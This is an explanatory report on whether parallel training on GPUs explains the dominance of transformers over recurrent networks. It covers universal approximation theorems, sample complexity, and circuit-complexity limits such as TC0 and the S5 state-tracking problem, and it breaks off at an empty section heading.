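# Parallel training on GPUs as the explanation for the dominance of transformers

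## The claim and what is needed to judge it

The transformer is the neural network design behind most of today's large language models, which run chatbots and coding agents. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and within a few years it had replaced recurrent networks (RNNs) as the standard design for language. The reason is still disputed. Greater expressive power is a poor explanation, because universal approximation theorems show that many families of model, including RNNs, can approximate almost any function as closely as desired once they are large enough. A popular alternative is that transformers became dominant because they train efficiently in parallel on GPUs, the graphics processors now used for much of the world's machine learning.

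### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of an imaginary model that, after "so long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

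Training uses text that already exists. At each position t the model gives some probability to the token that really came next, and the loss there is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss at t = −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)

If the text continues with "all", the model above incurs a loss of 0.82. Had it given "all" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. The training program averages the loss over all positions in a batch of text, adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this with the next batch. The text itself supplies the correct next token at every position, so no one has to label it and a training set can be very large. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on more than 15 trillion tokens. At that scale, a design that processes text ten times faster has a large practical advantage.

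During training, when the model predicts the wrong token at one position, the training program still uses the true token as input for the next prediction. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). Every input to every prediction is therefore known before any computation starts. During generation, by contrast, the sixth token cannot serve as input until the model has produced it. So training can run in parallel even though generation cannot, provided the network can use all those known tokens at once.

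### What a GPU does well

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores specialized in matrix multiplication and connected to fast memory. Google's TPU has the same basic design, according to *How to Think About TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model, and the term "accelerator" covers both. An accelerator is limited by how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can hold, according to *All About Rooflines*, also in How To Scale Your Model.

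Large matrix multiplications suit these limits because the chip uses each number it fetches many times. Multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, stored at two bytes per number, by the vector for a single token takes about 34 million operations and moves about 34 million bytes, or one operation per byte. Multiplying it by the vectors for 4,096 tokens together takes 4,096 times the arithmetic but only about three times the data movement, or about 1,400 operations per byte. This ratio is called arithmetic intensity, and Stanford CS149 (2025), a university course on parallel computing, lists high arithmetic intensity among the reasons AI models run well on GPUs. A chip that handles tokens one by one and has to fetch the weights each time spends most of its time waiting for memory.

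### How the two networks process a sequence

An RNN keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector that represents token t. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a computer can prepare all the x's at once but must compute the hidden states h one after another, and that the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, must also go step by step. Teacher forcing doesn't remove this limit, because it supplies the true tokens from the text but not the hidden states, and computing the thousandth hidden state requires the 999 before it.

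A GPU can still run an RNN over many separate texts in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues objected that recurrence rules out parallel work within a single training example. This matters more as examples get longer, because memory then limits how many fit in a batch.

A transformer has no hidden state to wait for. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares each query with the keys at other positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

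Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key and softmax is the function that produces the weights. A small feedforward network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. For next-token prediction a mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so that their weights become zero; otherwise the network could simply copy the answer. One pass over n tokens thus yields n predictions, each based only on the tokens up to that point. The chain of steps that must wait for one another grows with the number of layers (six in each half of the 2017 model) and does not grow with the text.

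*Transformer*, the blog post that announced the design (Uszkoreit, 2017), illustrates the difference with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". An RNN has to carry information through every word between "bank" and "river" before it can identify the kind of bank. A transformer that reads the whole sentence, as the input half of a translation model does, can connect the two words in one step.

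During generation the advantage disappears and partly reverses. The transformer, like an RNN, must then produce one token at a time. As the textbook chapter *Transformers* explains, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but it must still compare each new token with everything stored. The computation per token therefore grows as the text gets longer, whereas an RNN's stays constant. Over a whole sequence, attention takes time proportional to the square of the length, while an RNN takes time proportional to the length, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) sets out.

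*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer with an added recurrent link from each token to the next. Exact training of small versions on 256-token sequences took 256 stages that had to run one after another, while an approximate method took three. Exact training gave better models, by at most 0.004 bits per byte of text, but was prohibitively slow at the project's main scale. The evidence is limited to short sequences and models of 8 and 12 layers, but it suggests that computing the recurrence exactly slows training greatly for a small gain in quality.

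### The case made in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer on three measures. In their table, n is the length of the sequence, d is the length of the vector at each position, k is the width of the filter that a convolutional network slides along the text, and r is the size of the neighborhood when attention covers only nearby positions. O(n) means that a quantity grows in proportion to n, and O(1) means that it does not grow with n.

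| Layer type | Operations per layer | Sequential operations | Maximum path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n²·d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n·d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k·n·d²) | O(1) | O(logₖ n) |
| Self-attention, restricted | O(r·n·d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

The operation counts favor attention only when the sequence length n is smaller than the vector length d. By the table's counts, attention does about a tenth of the recurrent layer's work for a 50-token sentence and vectors of length 512, the size in the 2017 base model. This understates attention's work because it omits the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which are themselves of order n·d², so the case for the transformer does not rest on total arithmetic.

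The parallelism argument is based on the column for sequential operations. The path length column counts the steps a signal must travel between the two most distant positions. Vaswani and colleagues included it because networks learn long-range connections more easily over short paths. That is a claim about learning, and it would hold even on a machine with no parallel hardware. Convolutional layers help distinguish the two properties. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, notes that they share attention's parallel computation but have longer paths.

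"Attention Is All You Need" reported training two transformers on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the smaller in 12 hours and the larger in 3.5 days. On English-to-German translation they scored 27.3 and 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. Both beat the earlier systems. Google's recurrent GNMT had scored 24.6, or 26.3 when the outputs of several copies were combined, and the convolutional ConvS2S had scored 25.2. By the paper's estimates, training took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the smaller transformer, 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for ConvS2S, and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for both GNMT and the larger transformer.

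Vaswani and colleagues did not get those figures by counting arithmetic operations. They multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each type of GPU. For the smaller transformer that is 43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 trillion operations per second, which gives the 3.3 × 10¹⁸. A network that left its GPUs idle for most of the run would therefore get the same figure as one that did several times the arithmetic in the same time on the same GPUs. The comparison establishes that the transformer took less GPU time, adjusted for GPU speed, to reach a given quality. It does not show whether the transformer needed less computation or did the computation faster, and the parallelism claim depends on which of these is true.

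There are hints for and against the claim. The hardware clearly influenced the transformer's design. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products over an older way of scoring matches, which in theory takes a similar amount of computation, because dot products could run on fast matrix multiplication code. But ConvS2S also trained in parallel, used about three times as much computation by the same estimate, and translated worse. A different team built it with different settings, so this is weak evidence. Within the transformer itself, replacing eight attention heads (separate attention operations that run side by side) with a single one lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU with computation held equal, so quality depended on more than the amount of computation.

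### The rival explanation

In a 2020 online comment about a talk by Jared Kaplan, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave two reasons why transformers stand out from other architectures. Kaplan had measured how loss falls as networks grow, and Gwern took the curves to mean that all architectures are in a sense "universal", since they scale similarly. This observation about trained networks is a much stronger statement than the approximation theorems, which concern what a network could represent with ideal weights. Gwern argued that transformers are "more compute-efficient on current hardware" and also easier to train, because they have direct access to the whole history, whereas an RNN must squeeze it into a hidden state. Gwern added that RNNs in practice lose track of text after a few hundred tokens.

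People who cite this comment for its point about hardware tend to leave out its point about direct access, which is a competing explanation for the dominance of transformers. If direct access matters a great deal, an RNN would perform worse than a transformer even on an imaginary machine that ran sequential steps instantly. Gwern's later tutorial proposal, *You Could've Invented Transformers*, emphasizes this explanation, focusing on the RNN's "hidden-state bottleneck".

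The two explanations are hard to separate because the 2017 design changed both at once. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) traces the slow training and the fading memory of RNNs to the same chain of n steps between the ends of a sequence. It also estimates, without showing the calculation, that an LSTM, the standard RNN before transformers, would need years to train on a trillion tokens, where current models need weeks. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) defines sequential computation as the number of operations that must run one after another on an infinitely parallel computer. It treats the length of the path along which the training signal travels as a separate quantity, so in principle an experimenter can change one and hold the other fixed.

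Direct access may not be the only competing explanation. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists several conditions for scaling, including an architecture that stays numerically stable and delivers a useful training signal to most of its parameters. A network can train in parallel without meeting either requirement.

### Three versions of the claim

"Transformers won because they train in parallel" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one may leave the others afloat.

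The claim can mean that parallel training was necessary, in the sense that no network that has to train step by step could have reached the same performance at an affordable cost. Evidence against this would be an LSTM or similar network that was trained strictly in sequence and matched a transformer at comparable cost and in comparable calendar time. An RNN that caught up only after someone found a way to train it in parallel would, if anything, support the claim, though it would also show that transformers are not the only networks that can be trained this way.

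A stronger claim is that parallel trainability was sufficient, so any expressive enough network that trained as efficiently on GPUs would have done as well. Evidence against this would be a network that matches the transformer's training speed on the same chips and data but predicts text worse, or fails at tasks the transformer can do. Structured recurrent models such as Mamba are candidates. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) notes that they restrict how their state may change so that a GPU can evaluate the whole sequence in parallel, which general nonlinear RNNs do not allow.

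The remaining version, that parallelism is the main difference between transformers and their rivals, is about proportions, and a little arithmetic makes it testable. The chip time a network needs to reach a given loss is

chip time = operations needed ÷ (peak speed of the chip × utilization)

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. Parallelism acts mostly on utilization, and easier learning acts on the operations needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LSTM needs three times the operations and reaches a tenth of the utilization. It then takes thirty times the chip time, and parallelism is the larger factor. Swap the three and the ten and the total is the same, but the claim is false. So the telling observation would be a comparison at equal operations in which most of the transformer's lead remains. The formula does leave out calendar time. A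 chain of sequential steps sets a minimum duration that extra chips cannot shorten, and the answer may also change with the size of the model and the length of the text.

Settling all this takes several kinds of evidence. Proofs of universality can rule out expressive power as an explanation, but they don't show what resources learning requires. Other proofs show what computing power a network gives up by being parallel. Hardware measurements provide the utilization figures, and experiments at equal computation provide the ratio of operations needed. Attention-free networks built for parallel training test sufficiency, while efforts to speed up nonlinear RNNs test necessity. Compressors, decision trees and other non-neural learners show how far expressive power and light computation can go on their own. Deployed systems show what companies chose with real money at stake, but this evidence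 is the hardest to interpret, because a design can also win a "hardware lottery", succeeding because it happened to suit the available chips and software.

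## Proofs that many kinds of model can represent any function

The original universality proofs concern a much simpler network than the transformer or the RNN. It takes a vector x of d numbers, passes N weighted sums of them through the same function σ, and adds up the results with further weights:

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Each term is one hidden unit. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) assumed that σ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 0 for large negative inputs and to 1 for large positive ones. He proved that for any continuous function f on the unit cube (every input between 0 and 1) and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε everywhere on the cube.

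The theorem fixes the function and the tolerance first, then allows N to be as large as they require and the weights to be any size. Universality is therefore a property of the whole family of such networks, not of any single one. The function must be continuous because a sum of continuous units cannot reproduce a sudden jump. Classification targets do jump from one class to another, but Cybenko proved that a network can classify correctly except on a region of arbitrarily small volume. The proof works by contradiction, so it does not give the weights or a value for N.

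Other mathematicians soon relaxed the conditions. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) covered Borel measurable functions, a very broad class that includes functions with jumps. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) showed that σ can be any continuous, bounded function that is not constant. Many choices of σ therefore give universal networks, but polynomials don't, because units that compute cubics, for example, can only add up to another cubic. Hornik also cautioned that universal networks need not perform equally well in practice, and mentioned computational efficiency as a separate matter.

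### Transformers and recurrent networks

A sequence model takes in n vectors and outputs n vectors. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved that transformers can approximate any continuous function of this kind on a compact (closed and bounded) domain, provided they have trainable position encodings, which are vectors added to the tokens to mark their order. The length n is fixed in advance. Each layer needs only two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, but there is no limit on the number of layers. The error is averaged over inputs, so the approximation may be poor on a small set of them. *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) later bounded the worst-case error for a somewhat smoother class of functions.

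Yun and colleagues' proof turns the transformer into a lookup table. Feedforward layers round the input to a point on a fine grid. Attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the whole sequence, so that the "I" in "I am happy" and the "I" in "I am Bob" get different numbers. Further feedforward layers map each number to the desired output. For n tokens of d numbers each and a grid of width δ, the construction needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. For ten tokens of one number each and a grid width of 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ layers. *Sumformer* (Alberti, Dern and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof that needs only one attention layer, and extends the result to Linformer and Performer, which replace full attention with operations that take less computation.

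*Minimal Width for Universal Property of Deep RNN* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching theorem for RNNs. Deep RNNs can approximate any continuous function whose output at each position depends only on the inputs up to that position, which is the kind of function needed for next-token prediction. The result also holds for the LSTM and for the GRU, a simpler gated network. The sequence length is again fixed and the depth unlimited, but the width need not grow with the length. A width equal to the input vector's size plus the output vector's size plus three is enough. Jiao and colleagues argue that transformers are nonetheless more expressive than RNNs, because even their first output can depend on the last token. This is true of a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, but the mask in a language model removes the advantage.

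State-space models are a harder case, because they drop the nonlinear function from the recurrence to train in parallel, and many researchers had thought that function essential. Orvieto, De and colleagues proved in *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) that one linear recurrence followed by an ordinary feedforward network can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the past inputs. The recurrence only has to store the inputs, and the feedforward network computes the function from what is stored. If the inputs are two numbers, u₁ and then u₂, and the state has two entries that shrink by factors of 0.5 and 0.9 at each step, the entries end up as 0.5u₁ + u₂ and 0.9u₁ + u₂. Their difference is 0.4u₁, which gives u₁ and then u₂. Storing L unrelated numbers in this way takes L entries with L different factors, so in the worst case the state has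 to grow with the sequence.

In *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, Wang and Xue (2023) also proved universality, using five layers, and then proved that the influence of an early input on later outputs eventually fades exponentially in any stable model of this type. If each step multiplies an input's weight by a factor of 0.9, about 0.003 percent of the original weight is left after 100 steps. A factor closer to 1 delays the loss but does not prevent it. The two theorems are compatible because the universality theorem applies to a sequence length fixed in advance, with whatever state size and numerical precision that length needs. The decay result assumes fixed factors, so it does not cover models such as Mamba, whose factors depend on the input. Still, the decay is a difference from attention that matters for long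 texts, and the universality theorems do not capture it.

### Learners that are not neural networks

A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input x with stored inputs x₁, …, x_m. Its prediction is a weighted sum c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_m K(x, x_m), where the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs. *Universal Kernels* (Micchelli, Xu and Zhang, 2006) calls a kernel universal if such sums, with enough terms, can approximate any continuous function on any compact set. The Gaussian kernel, which decreases smoothly with the distance between inputs, is universal.

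A decision tree cuts the input space into boxes and predicts a constant in each. With small enough boxes, it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Yun and colleagues begin their proof for transformers the same way, by approximating the target function with a piecewise constant one.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the most similar stored example, also produces constant pieces. Taking a vote among the k nearest examples gives a stronger guarantee, called universal consistency, which means that as the number of examples n grows, the error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve, whatever the distribution of the data. This holds if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, and if the inputs have finitely many dimensions. The result is Charles Stone's 1977 theorem, and *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces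 and Nagata dimension* (2020) includes a proof. The theorem fails in infinite-dimensional space, according to *Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?* (2011).

Stone's theorem is about learning from data, whereas Yun and colleagues proved only that suitable transformer weights exist. Nearest neighbours has had a guarantee of this sort for decades without becoming the dominant method, so such guarantees do not determine which method dominates.

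### How many points a simple curve needs

The function y = x² on the interval from −1 to 1 shows what universality can cost. Store m points at equal spacing, each in the middle of its own stretch of width 2/m, together with their correct values. To predict at x, find the nearest stored point s and return s². The error is

|x² − s²| = |x − s| · |x + s|

Every x is within r = 1/m of a stored point. The curve is steepest at the ends, so the worst case is x = 1 with s = 1 − r, where the error is r(2 − r). Keeping this at or below 0.01 requires r ≤ 1 − √0.99 ≈ 0.00501, and hence m ≥ 199.5, so 200 is the smallest number of equally spaced points that suffices.

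A decision tree with well-placed cuts does better. Each constant piece can cover a band of y-values 0.02 high, and there are 50 such bands between 0 and 1. The lowest band takes one piece, and the other 49 take two each, one on either side of zero, for a total of 99 pieces.

Now let the input have d coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and let the target be the average of their squares. On a grid with m points per coordinate, the worst error, at a corner, is still r(2 − r), so each coordinate still needs 200 values and the grid needs 200^d points: 40,000 in two dimensions, 8 million in three, and about 10²³ in ten. This growth is called the "curse of dimensionality". The nearest-neighbour rule is still universal in ten dimensions, but it is useless there for this target at this accuracy.

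A learner that assumes the answer is an average of one-variable functions avoids the curse of dimensionality. It needs one table of 200 entries per coordinate, or 2,000 entries in ten dimensions. If it also assumes that all the one-variable functions are the same, it needs only 200 entries instead of 10²³. RNNs and transformers make a comparable assumption by applying the same weights at every position. Assumptions that favor some functions over others before any data arrive are called a learner's inductive bias.

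### Size and data

At the end of his 1989 paper, Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Yun and colleagues showed that the exponential growth is unavoidable for transformers in the worst case, because if the target function is merely continuous, the network has to store a separate value for nearly every cube of the grid.

Jiao and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate any function of limited steepness to within error ε using at most on the order of ε^(−dn) parameters, where dn is the number of input values. With ten input values and an error of 0.01, that is 10²⁰ parameters, ignoring constant factors. This rate matches the best known upper bounds for feedforward networks and RNNs, so it gives no reason to prefer the transformer, though the networks may still need different sizes in practice.

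Smoother targets are cheaper. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured how much a function oscillates by a constant C, which adds up the strength of each frequency in the function multiplied by the frequency itself. If C is finite, a network with N hidden units can achieve a mean squared error of at most

(2rC)²/N

on a ball of radius r. The dimension does not appear in the exponent. By contrast, methods that combine N functions fixed in advance, such as polynomials, cannot guarantee an error below the order of (1/N)^(2/d). To make the error 100 times smaller, the network's bound calls for 100 times as many units. In ten dimensions the limit for fixed functions calls for 10 billion times as many terms.

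The network gains this advantage by adjusting its units to the target. RNNs and transformers both do that, so Barron's result helps explain why neural networks can beat older methods but not why one neural network beats another. Orvieto and colleagues use Barron's theorem to bound the size of their recurrent model. The constant C can also grow exponentially with the dimension, in which case the theorem no longer avoids the curse of dimensionality.

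More units also need more data. Barron gives a bound on the total error, up to a constant factor, for a network with N units fitted to M examples:

C²/N + (N·d/M) log M

The first term is the error of the best network of that size, which falls as N grows. The second is the error from estimating its weights on limited data, which rises with N. Choosing N to balance the two gives an error bound of order C·√((d/M) log M), as Barron showed in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the data halves the bound.

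Universality doesn't help a model with inputs that are missing from the data, and the no-free-lunch theorem explains why no learner can handle them well in general. For example, there are 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the eight three-bit strings. If a learner sees the correct answers for six strings, four functions fit these answers, one for each way of filling in the remaining two. For either unseen string, two of the four functions give 0 and two give 1. Averaged over the four, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen answers right, whether it is a transformer, a decision tree or a random guesser. To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias that suits the functions it will actually have to learn.

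Stone's theorem does not contradict this, because it applies when the data can grow until every region of the input space has plenty of examples. Training text never covers the possible inputs that well. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, while the 15 trillion training tokens of Llama 3.1 405B contain at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them. Real text uses only a small part of the possible sequences, but a language model still constantly has to predict in contexts it has never seen.

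*Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2022) proposed a definition of approximation that takes data into account. Under it, a family of networks approximates a class of target functions with sample complexity M if some training loss meets the following condition for every target in the class. With probability at least 0.99, the network with the lowest average loss on M random examples must have an expected error of at most ε on fresh inputs from the same distribution. The family must therefore contain a good network for each target, and M examples must be enough to identify one.

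They proved that feedforward networks meet this standard for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the size of the circuit but only logarithmically with the width of the network, so making the network much wider than necessary requires little extra data. For transformers, they considered Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that run for at most T steps. The number of examples needed grows polynomially in log T, the size of the machine's alphabet and its number of states. Existing bounds for earlier constructions would grow at least in proportion to T.

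Wei and colleagues were partly motivated by the fact that many expressivity proofs depend on infinitely precise numbers. With infinite precision, an RNN of fixed width can simulate any Turing machine, because it can store unlimited memory in the digits of its state. With finite precision, it has only finitely many states, so it cannot. The transformer result is more realistic than most because it doesn't rely on infinite precision, but it doesn't show that an RNN with a growing memory would need more examples. A transformer also has to write a long output to simulate a long computation.

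### Training and new inputs

The definition still assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss. Wei and colleagues point out that theorists have not settled when this happens, even for simple two-layer networks. Barron knew of no algorithm proven to run in polynomial time for the functions in the 1993 theorem.

Training can fail to find a good decision tree even when one exists. CART, the standard algorithm for growing a tree, is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes the single cut that reduces the error most. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two inputs exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise (the XOR function), with inputs spread evenly over the unit square. A tree with three cuts represents this function perfectly. But wherever CART makes its first cut, the average on each side is still one half, so no first cut reduces the error and CART's criterion doesn't favor the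 right one. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the interaction between the two inputs.

The original CART algorithm has no general consistency theorem for this kind of reason, though *A Bregman Perspective on Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) describes results that hold under extra assumptions. For example, *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) proves consistency when the target is a sum of one-variable functions, even if the number of input variables grows exponentially with the number of examples. The same boxes can represent both kinds of target, but the training algorithm reliably learns only the sums. LSTMs could have a similar problem if the weights they need exist but gradient descent rarely finds them.

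The theorems also do not constrain a model outside the domain they cover. The nearest-neighbour table for y = x² is accurate to 0.01 between −1 and 1, but at x = 3 it returns 0.99 instead of 9. A learner that assumes the curve is quadratic recovers it from three exact points and returns 9. The corresponding problem for sequence models is length. Song and colleagues restrict their theorem to sequences of a fixed length because errors generally accumulate from step to step.

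### Whether hardware is what remains

Transformers share universality with LSTMs, kernel methods and nearest neighbours, so universality cannot explain why transformers became dominant. Under the theorems, however, these kinds of model are equal only when their size and precision can grow without limit. At a fixed size they may differ in what they can compute, and transformers of fixed depth have provable limits. Differences in expressive power between networks of realistic size could therefore still explain the dominance of transformers.

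Universality supports the hardware explanation only if the families do not differ in anything else that matters. The proofs do not support that premise, because universality does not determine how many operations a network needs or how fully it uses the chip. In the ten-dimensional example, three learners stored 10²³, 2,000 and 200 numbers for the same function, a gap far too large for a faster chip to close. The gap between transformers and LSTMs is surely much smaller, but its size has to be measured. Transformers might have an inductive bias that suits language better, or need fewer examples to reach the same loss. Jiao and colleagues cite an analysis in which the number of examples that attention needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. This gives some support to the idea that transformers need fewer examples, but the analysis does not compare them with RNNs.

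Yun and colleagues credit parallel processing with making large transformers feasible to train, but they state this as background and did not test it. Their experiments bear more directly on the rival explanations. They took BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads whole passages, and replaced attention with simpler ways of mixing information between positions, including convolutions. Replacing attention in every layer made the model worse. Using convolutions in only the first one or two layers made it slightly better, but using them in more layers made it worse. Convolutions also process all positions in parallel, so a loss of parallelism cannot explain why the model got worse. But the convolutional layers had fewer parameters, and they mixed positions with fixed weights, whereas attention computes its weights from the input. The experiment therefore cannot show whether attention's advantage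 came from a better inductive bias or from greater expressive power at that size.

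## Proofs that training in parallel limits what a model can compute

The universality theorems fix the length of the input and let the network grow, whereas complexity theorists usually fix the network and let the input grow. In that setting, transformers and RNNs are no longer equivalent, and RNNs have the advantage on at least one kind of task.

### Circuit depth and the class TC0

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate ran as soon as its inputs were ready, the running time would equal the depth, however many gates ran at once. Depth corresponds to the "sequential operations" that Vaswani and colleagues counted in 2017.

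A threshold gate checks whether at least k of its inputs are 1, or whether at most k are. AND and OR gates are special cases. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for all input lengths n and a size that grows at most polynomially with n.

Circuits of this kind are good at counting. For example, two levels of gates are enough to decide whether an odd number of n bits are 1, for any n. The first level checks, all at once, whether at least one bit is 1, at least two are, and so on up to n. If three bits out of four are 1, the first three checks pass and the fourth fails, so two odd-numbered checks pass but only one even-numbered check does. The odd-numbered checks have one more pass than the even-numbered checks exactly when the number of 1s is odd, and a single gate in the second level can detect this.

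The class NC1 allows circuit depth to grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of levels. Its circuits use NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. NC1 contains all of TC0, and most complexity theorists believe it contains more, but nobody has proved this.

### Why transformers fall within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if each number inside it has O(log n) bits, where n is the number of input tokens. Their proof converts the transformer into a threshold circuit piece by piece.

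Most of the pieces are functions of very few bits, and a circuit can compute any such function as a lookup table, with one AND gate for each possible input. A function of 10 bits needs at most 1,024 of these gates. In general, c·log n bits need at most nᶜ gates, which is polynomial, and the table is three levels deep. The exception is the weighted sum in attention, which combines n numbers, but threshold circuits can add n numbers in constant depth. Since all positions run side by side, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

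3 + (9 + 2a)·d

where a is the depth of the addition circuit. The length n does not appear, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

These proofs let the number of bits of precision grow with the length of the text. Real models use a fixed number, which makes them weaker. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) showed that a transformer with fixed precision cannot spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, because the weights round to zero. For the common 16-bit formats, this happens only beyond roughly 10⁸ or 10⁴² tokens, depending on the format, so slowly growing precision describes real models better than constant precision does.

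Older proofs showed that transformers are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can. These proofs do not contradict the TC0 result, because they assume unlimited precision, as the similar result for RNNs does. They also let the transformer write tokens and read them back, whereas the TC0 theorem covers a single pass that ends in one prediction. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), includes a recent proof that transformers that can write an unlimited number of steps are Turing complete even at logarithmic precision.

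### Following five cups

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. Swapping positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 gives

ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → ACBDE

Making the second swap first gives a different result from the same three swaps:

ABCDE → ACBDE → CABDE → BACDE

The model therefore has to account for the order of the swaps, not just how often each one occurs. Mathematicians call the set of all 120 rearrangements of five things S5, and the S5 word problem is to work out the combined effect of a long list of these rearrangements. It is a simple case of state tracking, which a model also needs to follow the pieces in a chess game or the value of a variable in a program.

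A nonlinear RNN can solve it in one pass. There are 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so 1,200 hidden units, one for each combination, are enough for a sequence of any length. At each step, only the unit that matches both the current arrangement and the incoming swap switches on, and it determines the next arrangement. The nonlinear function matters because each unit must respond to the two together and to neither alone.

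A transformer must combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that very shallow circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into an S5 word problem, which makes the word problem one of the hardest in NC1. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Theorists believe the two classes differ, and therefore that no such transformer exists. With four cups instead of five, constant-depth threshold circuits can solve the problem.

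Even with five cups, a computer can do the task in fewer sequential steps than there are swaps. It can merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, then keep merging the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million. A transformer whose number of layers grew with log n could do the same.

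### Which linear RNNs share the limit

Linear RNNs such as Mamba have a hidden state, like the older RNNs that can track the cups, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proved that Mamba and S4, an earlier state-space model, are confined to TC0, as transformers are.

The reason lies in how the state changes. A linear RNN computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where bₜ comes from the current token and the matrix Aₜ, called the transition, determines what happens to the old state. An early input bᵢ reaches the final state as AₙAₙ₋₁…Aᵢ₊₁bᵢ, so the network's power depends on what these products of matrices can express.

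In S4 the transition is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix and contains no information about the swaps in between. In Mamba the transition depends on the input, but it is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor and never mixes entries. The products are then products of ordinary numbers, which constant-depth threshold circuits can compute. The order of the factors does not affect the result, but the final positions of the cups depend on the order of the swaps.

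The limit does not apply to a linear RNN whose transition matrix both depends on the input and mixes entries of the state. Let the state be the five numbers (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), one for each cup. For a swap of positions 1 and 2, Aₜ is the matrix that exchanges the first two entries, giving (2, 1, 3, 4, 5). The other swaps work the same way. This linear RNN tracks the cups perfectly with one layer. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* showed that a model of this general type, similar to one called Liquid S4, can represent the S5 task and learn it. In the same paper, one-layer nonlinear RNNs learned the task easily, while the standard linear models needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

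The richer transition requires more computation. Multiplying two full 64 by 64 matrices in the ordinary way takes 262,144 multiplications, compared with 64 for two diagonal ones. But the products can still be merged in pairs, as with the swaps, which is how the parallel scan trains many linear RNNs. A linear RNN can therefore gain state tracking without having to be trained one step at a time. Nonlinear RNNs in general have no such shortcut, because the combined effect of two nonlinear steps may have no compact description.

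### The parallelism tradeoff

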